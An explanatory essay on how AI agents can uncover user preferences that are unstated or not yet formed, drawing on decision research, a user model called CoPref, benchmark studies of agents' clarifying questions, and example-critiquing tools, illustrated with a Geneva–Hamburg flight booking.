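# How AI agents should handle preferences that users discover only after seeing a wrong result

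## Why people cannot state every constraint in advance

A delegated agent is an AI system that carries out a task for a user by taking actions such as searching, booking, buying or editing. The user usually describes the task in a sentence or two, and the agent has to fill in the rest. The description can leave out constraints, which are conditions the result must meet for the user to accept it. People often discover a constraint only when a result breaks it. An agent can ask questions first, show options before it commits to one, act and take corrections afterwards, or infer what the user would probably have said. The best choice depends partly on why the user didn't state the constraint.

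Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a day trip from Geneva to Hamburg, a route that Viappiani and Faltings's *Adaptive Suggestions for Example based Tools* uses to illustrate a planning tool for business travellers. She gives the date, mentions a late-morning meeting and says she wants to be home that night. The agent books an itinerary with one change of planes and 40 minutes between the two flights. She objects to the airport where she would change planes and to the short connection. She has disliked the airport for years and would have said so if the agent had asked, but she wasn't thinking about changes of plane. She had no view on connection times until she read the itinerary, saw that a late first flight would make her miss the meeting, and decided not to accept the risk.

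Her dislike of the airport is an *unsaid preference*, which a user already holds and could state if asked about the right feature. Her objection to the connection is an *unformed preference*, which a user cannot state until she has seen an example or heard an explanation.

A clarifying question, which the agent asks before it commits to a result, can uncover a preference the user already has, but not one she hasn't formed yet. For example, "Is there an airport you would rather avoid?" gets a true and useful answer. If the agent asks "What is the shortest connection you would accept?", the user may shrug, which does no harm, or she may reply "half an hour, I suppose". The agent then has a stated constraint that the 40-minute connection satisfies, so it books with more confidence than before. Asking about an unformed preference can therefore leave the agent worse off than not asking.

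### Preferences that people hold and fail to mention

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) measured what people leave out when they list their objectives. They asked MBA students to write down every objective that mattered in choosing an MBA programme, a choice the students had already made. The students then ticked the objectives relevant to them on a master list of 28 and matched these against what they had written. On average, the 62 students with usable answers had thought of 6.0 of the ticked objectives unaided and recognized another 7.6 only when they saw them on the list. 71% of the students had overlooked at least one of their own top five objectives.

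Time to think made little difference. In the third study, 28 students who were choosing a summer internship had a week to consider their objectives, with a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people. On average, they came up with 6.8 of the objectives they later ticked on a list and missed 7.9. On a nine-point importance scale, they rated the missed objectives 6.8 on average and their own 7.4.

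A checklist may invite agreement, so some of the objectives students ticked may have come from the list itself. Bond and colleagues included a bogus objective in the rating form of the internship study, and the students rated it only 2.9, so they were not approving everything. But this tests attention and cannot establish that the students held each ticked objective before reading it. Some of the 7.9 may well have been unformed. The safer reading is that people already hold a large share of the objectives they omit, but need a prompt to recall them.

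In a follow-up, *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) studied which prompts work. People produced more objectives when given category names, and also when warned that important objectives were missing and challenged to do better. Neither prompt lowered the quality of the objectives. Sample objectives helped less. An agent that asked the Hamburg traveller whether she had any wishes about times, airlines or airports would be using category names, and would very probably learn about the airport she dislikes.

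### Preferences that people build while choosing

The connection time is harder for her to state in advance, because she may not have a preference about it yet. Classical economic theory assumes that a person can rank all the options and picks the highest. In *Knowing What You Want*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein described a matching assumption about questioning as an article of faith among people who study values. The assumption is that careful questions bring out values people already have, and that the method of asking doesn't affect the answers.

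A group of psychologists came to reject both assumptions. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) wrote in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation and have to work out specific preferences from more basic values. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) argued in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* that consumers often lack well-defined preferences because their mental capacity is limited, so they construct them using whatever strategy suits the task. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1992) also took the constructive nature of judgment and choice as their theoretical theme in *Behavioral Decision Research*. Drawing on their work, Slovic denied in *The Construction of Preference* that people read their preferences off a "master list". He limited this claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as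 jobs, homes and surgical treatments, so it does not cover a dislike of one airport acquired over years of use.

In a classic experiment at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets. As Slovic recounts it, the safe bet in a typical pair gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24, while the long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Each chip was worth 25 cents, and both bets were worth nine chips on average. Players first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price they would accept for each. They chose the two bets about equally often but put the higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% reversed their preference by pricing the long shot higher.

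The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible objections to this result and designed a study to address them, but the reversals persisted. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later traced about 90% of the reversals to the difference between choosing a bet and pricing it, and only 10% to circular preferences. They argued that people who have to name a sum of money pay more attention to the sum they might win. Reversals did disappear in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Someone booking a single day trip gets no repetition or feedback, though someone who flies every week gets some.

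TheRESULT an agent gets may depend on how it phrases the question. A traveller's answers to "How much extra would you pay for a longer connection?" and "Which of these two itineraries do you prefer?" may contradict each other, even though both questions seem to be about the same preference. Still, findings about casino bets may not apply to flights, and inconsistent answers do not prove that the traveller had no preference.

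Simonson (2007) offers a rival view in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*. He accepts that context often shapes choices, but argues that much of the evidence reflects people's difficulty in judging absolute values and tradeoffs, which leads them to rely on whatever comparison is available. He holds that people also have stable "inherent preferences" that context does not determine, and that these can concern even products nobody has made yet. Such preferences have the most influence when people experience the thing in question, and some lie dormant until they encounter the right object. On this account, the traveller who objected to the 40 minutes had always hated having so little time to spare, and the itinerary activated that preference rather than creating it.

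A published reply, *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), answers that stable preferences are perfectly compatible with construction and that the notion of an "inherent" preference is unclear. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, in *The Synthesis of Preference*, side with Simonson on much of this, but they concede that it is currently difficult to test whether an inherent preference or a constructed one drove a particular choice. They propose a middle position. People have fairly stable dispositions towards broad qualities such as comfort or speed, and at the moment of choice they translate these into preferences about specific attributes. One of the formulas they cite, from Tversky and Simonson, expresses the mixture:

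V(x, S) = v(x) + θ · g(x, S)

Here V is the value a person puts on option x when choosing from the set S, v is the part of that value that stays the same whatever else is on offer, g is the part that depends on the set, and θ is the weight on g. If θ is zero, the set has no effect on V.

The middle position fits the Hamburg trip better than either extreme. The traveller had a stable wish to be at her meeting, and she stated it, but she could not translate it into a number of minutes because she did not know the flight times. When an agent is deciding whether to ask, it hardly matters whether the preference was dormant or did not exist, since a direct question fails either way. The difference matters a good deal when the agent shows her options, because they may help create the preference rather than only reveal it, and the agent would then be influencing what she wants.

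Designers of product-search tools had met the same difficulty in practice. Pu and Chen (2008), in *User-Involved Preference Elicitation for Product Search and Recommender Systems*, list several obstacles to learning what users want, including that "users are not aware of all preferences until they see them violated". Their example is a user who dislikes an intermediate airport but does not think to mention it until the system proposes a change of planes there. By the definitions above, that preference is unsaid, not unformed. A violation brings out both kinds, because it reminds the traveller of the airport and gives her the facts she needs to judge the connection. The agent therefore cannot tell from a complaint alone whether a question would have prevented it.

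People can discover a preference when they see an option that meets it, as well as when they see one that violates it. For example, a traveller may realise that she wants a two-hour connection when she sees one. Viappiani and Faltings studied example-critiquing, in which users state preferences by reacting to displayed options. In 79% of cases, the user stated a preference after seeing an option that at least partly met it. In the other 21%, all the options shown failed to meet it.

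### Search, experience and credence features

If an agent cannot learn some preferences just by asking, it has to know which ones. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) adapts a classification from the economics of information. Nelson in 1970 and Darby and Karni in 1973 classified product attributes by what a buyer needs in order to assess them. The paper applies their classification to whether a buyer wants an attribute, such as waterproofing in a boot, rather than whether the product has it.

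Users can form preferences about *search features*, such as price or size, without further information. For *experience features*, they need to see actual options before they can say what they like. *Credence features* require domain knowledge. For example, few shoppers can say whether they want viscose or lyocell until somebody explains how the fabrics differ.

On the Hamburg trip, the arrival time and the airport are search features for this traveller, and the length of the connection is an experience feature. A plausible credence feature is whether the two flights are on one ticket or two. If she does not know what happens to the second ticket when the first plane is late, she has no basis for a preference. Looking at ten itineraries will not give her one, so the agent has to explain what happens. Unsaid preferences therefore concern search features that the user did not mention, and unformed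 preferences concern experience or credence features.

### The CoPref model

Saracay and colleagues build these classes into a formal model of the user called CoPref, short for co-constructed preferences. F is the set of features a user might care about. The user has a target result in mind, and her preferred value for each feature is the target's value. She is not aware of all these preferences at once. Her *preference state* at turn t of the conversation, Sₜ, is the subset of F on which she has formed a preference so far.

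Earlier work, they argue, assumed an expert user, for whom Sₜ equals F from the first turn to the last. Such a user can answer any question perfectly, so the agent's best strategy is to ask a great many of them. In CoPref the first state S₁ is small, and it grows according to what the agent does:

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ ∪ {features that the agent raises at turn t through an action able to unlock them}

Three actions unlock features. A clarifying question unlocks only search features, an example option unlocks search and experience features, and a technical explanation unlocks search and credence features. At the end, the user judges the proposed result only by her final state.

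Under these rules, S₁ for the Hamburg booking contains the date, destination and meeting time. When the agent asks about airports, the traveller's answer adds the airport to the state. Asking about connection times adds nothing, but showing her an itinerary and pointing out its 40-minute connection adds the connection time. The number of tickets enters the state only after the agent explains why it matters. If it never does, the traveller cannot use that feature to choose between two itineraries that otherwise look alike, even when one is exactly what she would want. Missing knowledge therefore harms both the agent's search and the user's choice.

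Saracay and colleagues acknowledge two simplifications. One suitable action is always enough to form a preference, and a preference never changes or fades once formed. Real users may need an example and then an explanation, or may change their minds, so CoPref users are easier to work with than real ones. In the model, the target also exists before the conversation starts, so the agent's examples affect only whether the user knows what she wants, and the agent cannot talk her into wanting something else. Although the model is described in the language of construction, it is closer to Simonson's dormant preferences than to Slovic's constructed ones.

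### The human study behind the model

Before CoPref was used to drive simulated shoppers in a benchmark called CoShop, a study tested the model's premises on 25 people recruited by word of mouth. The participants were 16 women and 9 men, most of them apparently under 30. Each filled in an online form while imagining that they were shopping for a sweater with an AI agent that needed to know their preferences. Seven said they were very familiar with sweaters. The form had ten rounds, one for each feature: price, gender, intended style, belt or tie, shoulder style, collar style, placement of graphics, material, colour family and neckline.

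Each round opened with a direct question, such as which neckline the participant preferred. Participants could type an answer, say they did not care, or say they were unsure and ask for either examples or an explanation. Saracay and colleagues treated an answer or a statement of not caring as a sign of a search feature for that person, a request for examples as a sign of an experience feature, and a request for an explanation as a sign of a credence feature. Participants who asked for help received it, then had a second chance to state a preference. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the explanations.

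All 25 participants asked for help with at least one question. Fourteen (56%) asked for only one kind of help, either examples or explanations, and the other eleven (44%) asked for both kinds at some point. When participants asked for help with a feature, they went on to state a preference in 85% of the cases where they asked for examples and 75% of the cases where they asked for an explanation.

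The study's design limits how much we can conclude from the two percentages. There was no comparison group that heard the question a second time without seeing examples, so we can't tell how much of the 85% was due to the examples. The study counted any typed answer as a preference formed, whether or not the participant would have stood by it in a shop, which could overstate how many people formed preferences. Its scoring could also understate how many people settled the matter, because it counted participants as failures if they looked at the examples and sincerely concluded "I don't care". The sample was also small and young, and nobody had to buy or wear the sweater.

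The first-round answers may be unreliable too. The study counted a typed reply as a settled preference, but the casino players had also given prices when asked, and those prices contradicted their own choices. For some of the apparent search features, participants may have had no formed preference and improvised an answer. Others may have asked for examples out of curiosity, since doing so took only one click. The study is good evidence that people differ from the expert user, who needs no help on any feature, but weak evidence of how often they do.

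Its most useful result for agent design is that the class of a feature can differ between people. The economic literature assigns each feature to one class for everybody, but here gender was the only one of the ten features that fell into the same class for all participants. Requests for explanations were rare and clustered on a few features, chiefly shoulder style and the presence of a belt or tie, so some features seem harder in general. But an agent cannot look up a feature's class in a fixed table. Suppose a consultant who flies every week and an occasional traveller type the same request. The consultant may have a firm rule that connections must last at least an hour, so the 40-minute connection would break an unstated preference that one question could have uncovered. For the occasional traveller, the same question would come too early.

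## The case for asking before acting

The argument for asking is that a question can be much less trouble for the user than a mistake. The Hamburg traveller needs a few seconds to answer "Is there an airport you would rather avoid?" A ticket through the wrong airport may cost her the fare, or take her an hour on the phone to the airline. If the mistake is a hundred times as bad for her as the question, and her answer would settle the matter, asking is better whenever the agent's chance of guessing wrong is above 1%, and few agents can be 99% sure of a stranger's preferences.

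The argument for asking first is strongest when the user cannot undo the action. Once an agent has sent an email, deleted a folder or bought a non-refundable ticket, a correction comes too late. Asking beforehand works as well for these actions as for reversible ones.

Asking also leaves the decision with the user. An agent that silently guesses right has still chosen for her, and she may never learn there was a choice. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, treat asking as one of six behaviours by which an AI assistant can support human agency, meaning a person's capacity to shape her future by acting. They gave assistants simulated requests that lacked crucial information and scored the replies out of ten, deducting four points if the questions missed the most critical unknown. Taking all six behaviours together, they found low to moderate support for agency across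 25 language models. They concede that an experienced user may know her request is ambiguous and still want the most useful single answer immediately. This matters more for a chatbot than for an agent acting for the user, because it is easier to skip a paragraph based on a wrong assumption than to return a ticket bought on one.

But a user who has answered questions may check the result less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), 180 participants read responses from a language model, some of which contained an error. Participants later said they had noticed the error in 40% of the faulty responses that followed clarifying questions, compared with 50% of those that did not. They also agreed with the faulty passage more often after questions (66% compared with 57%). Perhaps people relax once they have been consulted. The user then keeps control of the point the agent asked about but loses some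 control over the rest of the result.

### What the laboratories' specifications say

OpenAI's Model Spec is its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The version of 27 October 2025 discusses the risk that a model misunderstands its task, such as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). To reduce this risk, the assistant should work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a similar instruction from an earlier version, to state assumptions and ask when appropriate. That version classed it as a guideline, which other instructions can override.

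Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures, so the model has to weigh each case for itself.

"As appropriate" doesn't specify how unsure an agent must be before it asks or which question it should ask first, so a developer who wants to follow either document still has to decide both.

### How an agent chooses a question

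One standard method for choosing what to ask comes from Bayesian experimental design, the statistical theory of choosing the experiment likely to provide the most information. Here, the agent's question is the experiment and the user's reply is the data.

The agent first lists its guesses about what the user wants and gives each a weight, which is the probability that the guess is right. Suppose that only two itineraries would get the traveller to her meeting and home the same night. Airline A operates both, a cheap one through Frankfurt and a dearer one through Munich. The agent does not know whether she prefers airline A or airline B, or whether she refuses to change planes at Frankfurt. That gives four guesses, with invented weights:

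| Guess | Preferred airline | Changing at Frankfurt | Weight | Best itinerary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | accepts | 0.4 | Frankfurt |
| 2 | B | accepts | 0.4 | Frankfurt |
| 3 | A | refuses | 0.1 | Munich |
| 4 | B | refuses | 0.1 | Munich |

Next, the agent measures its uncertainty by the entropy of the weights:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the weight of guess i, and entropy is measured in bits. Entropy is zero when one guess has all the weight and 2 bits when four guesses are equally likely. The guesses in the table have an entropy of 1.72 bits.

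The agent then scores each candidate question by its expected information gain, the amount by which the reply should reduce the entropy on average. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, write it as

I(G; A | Q, x) = E_A [ H(G | x) − H(G | x, Q, A) ]

where G is what the user wants, x is the conversation so far, Q is the question, A is the reply, and E_A is the average over possible replies, each weighted by its probability.

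If the agent asks "Which airline do you prefer?" and the traveller says A, only guesses 1 and 3 remain. The agent rescales their weights to 0.8 and 0.2, which leaves an entropy of 0.72 bits. If she says B, guesses 2 and 4 remain, with the same weights and entropy. The expected gain is 1.72 − 0.72 = 1 bit. If the agent instead asks "Would you mind changing at Frankfurt?", either reply leaves two equally likely guesses and 1 bit of entropy, so the expected gain is only 0.72 bits.

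The agent therefore asks about the airline. After her reply, it updates the weights, scores the remaining questions again, and stops asking when the best one scores below a threshold. The Frankfurt question still scores 0.72 bits, so with a threshold of 0.8 the agent stops asking and books the cheap itinerary.

### Uncertainty that makes no difference to the choice

The traveller's answer to the airline question could not have changed the booking, because Airline A operates both itineraries. Her answer removed more than half of the agent's uncertainty, but the chance of buying a ticket that she will refuse stayed at 20%. With a threshold of 0.5 bits, the agent would have gone on to ask about Frankfurt and booked an acceptable ticket, but she would still have had to answer the useless airline question.

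The flaw is treating every bit of uncertainty as equally worth removing. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) instead proposes scoring a question by its value of information, the expected improvement in the result. By this measure, the airline question is worth nothing. *CONTRA* (2026) applies a related idea to programming. Its method, which relies partly on running code, looks for questions whose answers would change how the program behaves. It produced consistent gains with four coding agents.

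Real agents face further difficulties that a table of four guesses does not show. There is no fixed list of what a user might want or how she might reply, and Deng and colleagues point out that averaging over all the possibilities for every candidate question takes too much computation. *BED-LLM* (2025) adds that the gain an agent predicts may not match the language model's actual uncertainty once the reply arrives. The method also assumes that the user has an answer, which is false when her preference is unformed.

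### What agents gain by asking

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a test that favours asking. They took 500 real software issues, mostly bug reports, from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and had GPT-4o rewrite each one with much less detail. Coding agents then worked in three settings: with the full issue, with the shortened issue alone, and with the shortened issue plus a simulated user, which is a language model playing the user. The simulated user had the full issue and answered only from it, or said that it did not have the information if the answer was not there.

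When their instructions required them to ask questions, agents solved up to 74% more issues than with the shortened text alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full issue, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. The better agents also asked better questions. The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and asked only about what they could not find there. Sonnet 4 gained nearly as much information from 4.0 questions per issue as Qwen 3 Coder did from 6.0. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that a user would be unlikely to know.

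The agents were worse at deciding whether to ask, and almost never did so without encouragement. When told it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask on 44% of the shortened issues. A prompt saying that questions were critical to success cut this to 18%, and the model asked needlessly on only 3% of the complete issues. The same prompt led Llama 3.1 to ask on 93% of the complete issues, while Qwen 3 Coder did not ask under any prompt. Newer models have surpassed all of these, so the error rates are dated. The size of the possible gain is better evidence, though it comes from a simulated user that may be more cooperative than real people.

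### What current agents ask about

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 74 web tasks. In 38 tasks the agent had to find information on live websites, and in 36 it had to act on copies of real sites, for example by ordering food or sending an email. Each task had an original instruction and four rewrites, each by a simulated user with a different profile, such as a domain expert or a retired person. These users put the instruction in their own words and could leave out requirements and add new ones. The agent saw only the request and could ask the simulated user up to five questions. On average, agents met 69% of the requirements when given the original instruction and 44% when given a rewrite.

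GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 23.0% of its runs on rewritten information tasks and 53.5% of its runs on rewritten action tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8% and 49.3%, respectively. The other seven models each asked in fewer than 5% of the information runs, even though users left out the most in those tasks. Of the 609 questions from all nine models, 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. GPT-6 Astra asked the most questions, 158, but only 15% of them were about omitted requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 asked 122, 27% of them about omitted requirements.

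Some of the 53% is probably less wasteful than it looks. Many simulated users asked to review the work before the agent took the final step, and on action tasks the agents asked a question in 78% of those runs, mostly to confirm. A question like "Shall I send this offer now?" may repeat something the user has said, but the user asked for the chance to answer it. The low share of questions about omissions is harder to excuse. Even when agents asked about an omitted requirement, they went on to meet it in only 10 of 33 cases on information tasks and 14 of 20 on action tasks.

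Agents ask more often on difficult tasks, so a simple comparison of runs with and without questions would be misleading. Li and colleagues therefore reran GPT-6 Astra on every request and required it to ask at least one question before acting. It asked 2.4 questions per run and took 9.5 more steps. Completion on the rewritten requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421, a drop small enough to be chance. On action tasks with the original, already complete instructions, it fell from 0.583 to 0.472. In the runs that newly failed, the simulated user had answered with a constraint that the task did not contain, such as the wrong year, and the agent followed it.

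Compulsory questions helped every model in Ambig-SWE, which seems to directly contradict this result, but the two experiments differed in what was missing and who answered. In Ambig-SWE, Vijayvargiya and colleagues deleted information that agents needed, and their simulated user did not invent any. In PersonaCUABench, only 17% of the runs that did worse than the original instruction lost points solely on requirements the user had never raised. In 60% of these worse runs, the agent used what the user said and still got something wrong. A question might have helped where the agent misread the request, but not where it understood the request and carried it out badly. In the main experiment, 78% of the simulated user's answers added details absent from the task, and 9% conflicted with it. Asking helps most when missing information is the main obstacle and the user has that information.

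The invented answers are partly a fault of the experiment, but real users may also make up answers. The traveller, for example, might do so if asked for the shortest connection she would accept.

### Missing constraints that nothing reveals

An agent may also fail to ask because nothing goes wrong while it works. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates this problem from other kinds of missing information. The researchers adapted 48 computer tasks and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete, and in the other six the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They tested five models in four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with context and runs its tools, for 20,160 runs in total. They scored finishing the work and obeying the constraints separately, and counted a run as successful only if it did both.

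When the constraints were missing from the instructions, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, about the same as with complete instructions (77.0%). But they obeyed the constraints in only 4.7% of runs, compared with 98.7% with complete instructions, and their success rate fell from 76.5% to zero. In one task, for example, an agent can set every permission on a directory correctly and still fail because it read a credential file that was off limits.

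A user who forgets to state a rule will still judge the result by it, so it makes sense to fail an agent for breaking a rule that nobody told it, even if that may seem unfair.

Agents in this benchmark received no replies to their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how often they would have succeeded with answers. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. This raised the estimated success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. Even after the substitution, agents would have obeyed the missing constraints in only 9.4% of runs, so they must have asked questions in at most about a tenth of those runs.

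The gap probably exists because an agent can keep working without knowing a constraint, but not without knowing the goal. An agent that asks only when it is stuck will therefore ask about goals and break constraints it does not know about. A defender of asking can answer that the agent should review its plan before any consequential step and ask which of its actions the user might forbid. The estimates do not show how well that policy would work, because they cover only the questions agents chose to ask.

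### Questions about what the user has already said

Users complain that agents ask for information they already have. *EA-Bench* (2026) gives examples from current models. GPT-6 Astra asked whether a credit against a bill had been applied or was still pending, although the task file stated that it was in effect. Kimi K3 asked for a home address that the file gave as the confirmed destination. Both agents completed their tasks, so the questions only wasted the user's time and tried her patience. But a user who has to repeat herself may stop reading the questions, including the important ones. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with information removed, checks for repeated questions, questions that the prompt already answers, and heavy questioning that improves the result little.

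The main reply to this complaint is that asking is a skill and developers can train it. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a small model to answer questions about financial tables, some of them ambiguous about, say, which year the user meant. The training rewarded each clarifying question by how much the reply helped:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

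A separate, unchanging copy of the model supplied the probabilities P. Since the correct answer is known during training, the score does not need to average over everything the user might want. It also avoids the flaw in the airline example, because a reply that makes no difference to the answer gets a score of zero. A second reward trained the model when to ask. The model received a bonus for asking about an ambiguous query, and a penalty for asking about a clear query or failing to ask about an ambiguous one.

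Before training, when the prompt let the model choose whether to ask a question, it asked one for 33% of the ambiguous queries and 41% of the clear ones, which is worse than asking at random. After training, it asked for 87% of the ambiguous queries and 26% of the clear ones. This is a large improvement, but only 16% of the queries in the dataset are ambiguous, so about six in ten of the trained model's questions are still in response to clear queries. Users who mostly write clear requests would still have reason to complain.

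Other results from 2026 also suggest that the quality of questions matters. Deng and colleagues trained a small model to interrupt an agent with questions during simulated customer-service tasks. The untrained version interrupted 4.2 times per task and slightly lowered the agent's success rate. The trained version interrupted 1.3 times and raised the success rate from 15.4% to 17.8%. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask relevant software questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's performance with 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

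Teaching models when to stop asking has proved harder than teaching them what to ask. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) found that training improved the questions, but trained models that could choose how many to ask stopped too early and missed useful information. With patient simulated users, one model got answers to 1.9 fewer questions than when the experiment set the number based on how much information was missing. Another model, trained with impatient simulated users, got answers to 4.8 fewer, and this training did not clearly help it when later users were also impatient.

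## The case for showing options before committing

The Hamburg traveller can't say what connection time she wants until she sees an itinerary, so asking her better questions won't help. People often recognize what they want, or what they can't accept, without being able to describe it in advance. The agent should therefore show her a few concrete options before it books, buys or sends anything. This works for any task the agent can preview. For example, it can show two drafts of an email before sending one, or list files before deleting them.

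Options also show the user what she would have to give up. If the agent asks whether she would like a longer connection, she will probably say yes, since she doesn't know the price. If it shows her that another half hour costs 50 francs, she can decide whether it is worth the money. The agent has not bought anything yet, so if she rejects an option, she loses only the time she spent reading it.

### Example-critiquing

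Example-critiquing is much older than today's language models. Chen and Pu, in *Experiments on the Preference-Based Organization Interface in Recommender Systems*, trace it to RABBIT, a 1982 tool for querying databases. The method works as follows:

1. The user states whatever preferences she has in mind.
2. The tool shows her a few options that fit them.
3. She responds with a critique, such as "cheaper" or "not through that airport".
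4. The tool adds the critique to its model of her preferences and shows new options.
5. She repeats steps 3 and 4 until she sees an option she wants.

The user never has to answer a question about a preference she doesn't have.

The fourth step matters because some tools respond only to the latest critique. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2006) gives the example of a student looking for a cheap, unfurnished place within ten minutes of her university. The tool shows her a furnished room for 400 francs. She asks for something unfurnished and gets an apartment for 600 francs, 14 minutes away. She asks for something closer and gets a similar apartment for 800 francs. When she asks for something cheaper, the tool returns to the previous apartment. It never shows her the unfurnished studio for 600 francs, five minutes away, that she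 would have liked best. A tool that keeps all her critiques finds the studio after the second one.

*Evaluating Preference-Based Search Tools* (Viappiani et al., 2006) compared example-critiquing with tools that ask for everything at the start through a form. Example-critiquing gave almost three times the accuracy, with slightly more effort from users. A form can't follow up on an answer, but a good agent can, so its questions would probably narrow the gap.

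One problem with forms is that people answer questions on which they have no preference. Suppose a form asks the student whether she wants a room, a studio or an apartment. She doesn't care, but she wants an unfurnished place and thinks apartments are more likely to be unfurnished, so she answers "apartment". The tool now favours apartments over the studio. Viappiani and colleagues call her answer a *means objective*, a stand-in for what she actually wants. An agent that asks the Hamburg traveller which airline she prefers could also get a means objective, if she names an airline only because she thinks it is punctual.

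Chen and Pu report an earlier trial in which users needed 29 rounds on average when they critiqued one feature at a time. They needed only 6 when they chose ready-made critiques that covered several features, such as "different manufacturer, lower processor speed and cheaper". In Chen and Pu's own study of 44 people, ready-made critiques saved more time and effort when they took account of the user's stated preferences.

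### Suggestions

If a tool shows only the options that best fit the stated preferences, those options tend to look alike. Someone who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life may see only laptops that weigh three kilograms. She compares them with one another and never thinks to ask for a lighter one. Viappiani and colleagues attribute this to *anchoring*, the tendency to judge things against an available reference point.

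Their remedy is to add *suggestions*, options that are not the best under the preferences the user has stated but would probably become the best if she turned out to have another one. This fits Viappiani and Faltings's finding that users state most of their preferences after seeing an option that at least partly meets them.

To find suggestions, the tool gives each option o a score:

score(o) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − Pᵢ · δᵢ)

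The product runs over the features the user hasn't mentioned. Pᵢ is the probability that she has an unstated preference about feature i, and δᵢ is the probability that such a preference would put option o ahead of every option that now beats it. The score is roughly the chance that one more preference would make o a contender for the best option.

Suppose the Hamburg traveller has also asked for the lowest fare, and the agent finds five itineraries that get her to the meeting and home the same night. The fares and times are invented. Each Pᵢ is 0.5, as in Viappiani and colleagues' example.

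| Itinerary | Fare (francs) | Change at | Connection | δ for airport | δ for connection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | Frankfurt | 40 min | – | – | already best |
| B | 250 | Frankfurt | 45 min | 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| C | 290 | Munich | 70 min | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| D | 320 | Frankfurt | 85 min | 0 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| E | 480 | Munich | 100 min | 0 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Two itineraries, A and B, cost less than C. Both go through Frankfurt, so if she has a preference between the airports, there is an even chance that it favours C, and δ for the airport is 0.5. C's connection is 25 minutes longer than the longer of the other two, and the longest and shortest connections in the table differ by 60 minutes. The formula divides 25 by twice 60, because she might want a shorter connection rather than a longer one, and gives a δ of 0.21. C's score is 1 − (1 − 0.25)(1 − 0.104) = 0.33.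 For E, δ for the airport is zero because C also goes through Munich and costs less.

The agent therefore shows her A as the best match and C as a suggestion. When she sees the two airports side by side, she remembers that she dislikes Frankfurt. She also sees that she can get a safer connection for 50 francs more, and decides she wants it. The suggestion has brought out a preference she hadn't mentioned and helped her form a new one.

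A simpler rule would show her the option most unlike A, which is E. She would probably dismiss it because of the fare, and might conclude that avoiding Frankfurt costs 240 francs when it costs only 50. Pu, Viappiani and Faltings make this argument with eight flights in *Increasing User Decision Accuracy using Suggestions*. The flight most unlike the cheapest ones costs 900 instead of 200 and arrives at six in the evening, although the user wants to arrive by noon.

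In simulations with 100 randomly generated options, Viappiani and colleagues also found that their rule uncovered about 96% of the simulated users' preferences, compared with 57% for showing the most varied options and 29% for showing options with extreme values. But the simulated users stated a preference whenever it would make a displayed option the best. The rule assumes that users behave this way, and only a test with real users could check that assumption.

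### The studies of students looking for housing

Viappiani and colleagues ran their tests on FlatFinder, a website where students searched real housing offers from a university database. One version showed the six best matches, while the other showed the three best matches and three suggestions. In an online trial with 63 active users, those who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences to their initial ones, compared with 0.64 for those who didn't. Both groups went through about three rounds of critiques.

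Stating more preferences is useful only if it leads to a better choice. To measure this, the researchers had 40 students search both with and without suggestions, then read all 100 offers and pick the one they liked best. A choice counted as accurate if it matched that offer. Students who began without suggestions were accurate 45% of the time, and 80% of the time when they searched again with them. Students who began with suggestions were accurate 72% of the time, and 67% of the time when they searched again without them.

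The 80% figure slightly overstates the benefit of the suggestions, because those students were searching for the second time. The fairest comparison is between the two groups' first searches, 45% and 72%. With about 20 students in each group, the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Still, practice alone doesn't explain the improvement, since the other group did no better on its second search.

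The suggestions did not add to the students' effort. Students needed about four rounds with suggestions and six without, and their first searches took about eight minutes either way. The extra preferences also seem to have helped. Among students who missed their favourite on the first search, 83% of those who then stated more preferences found it on the second, compared with 45% of the rest.

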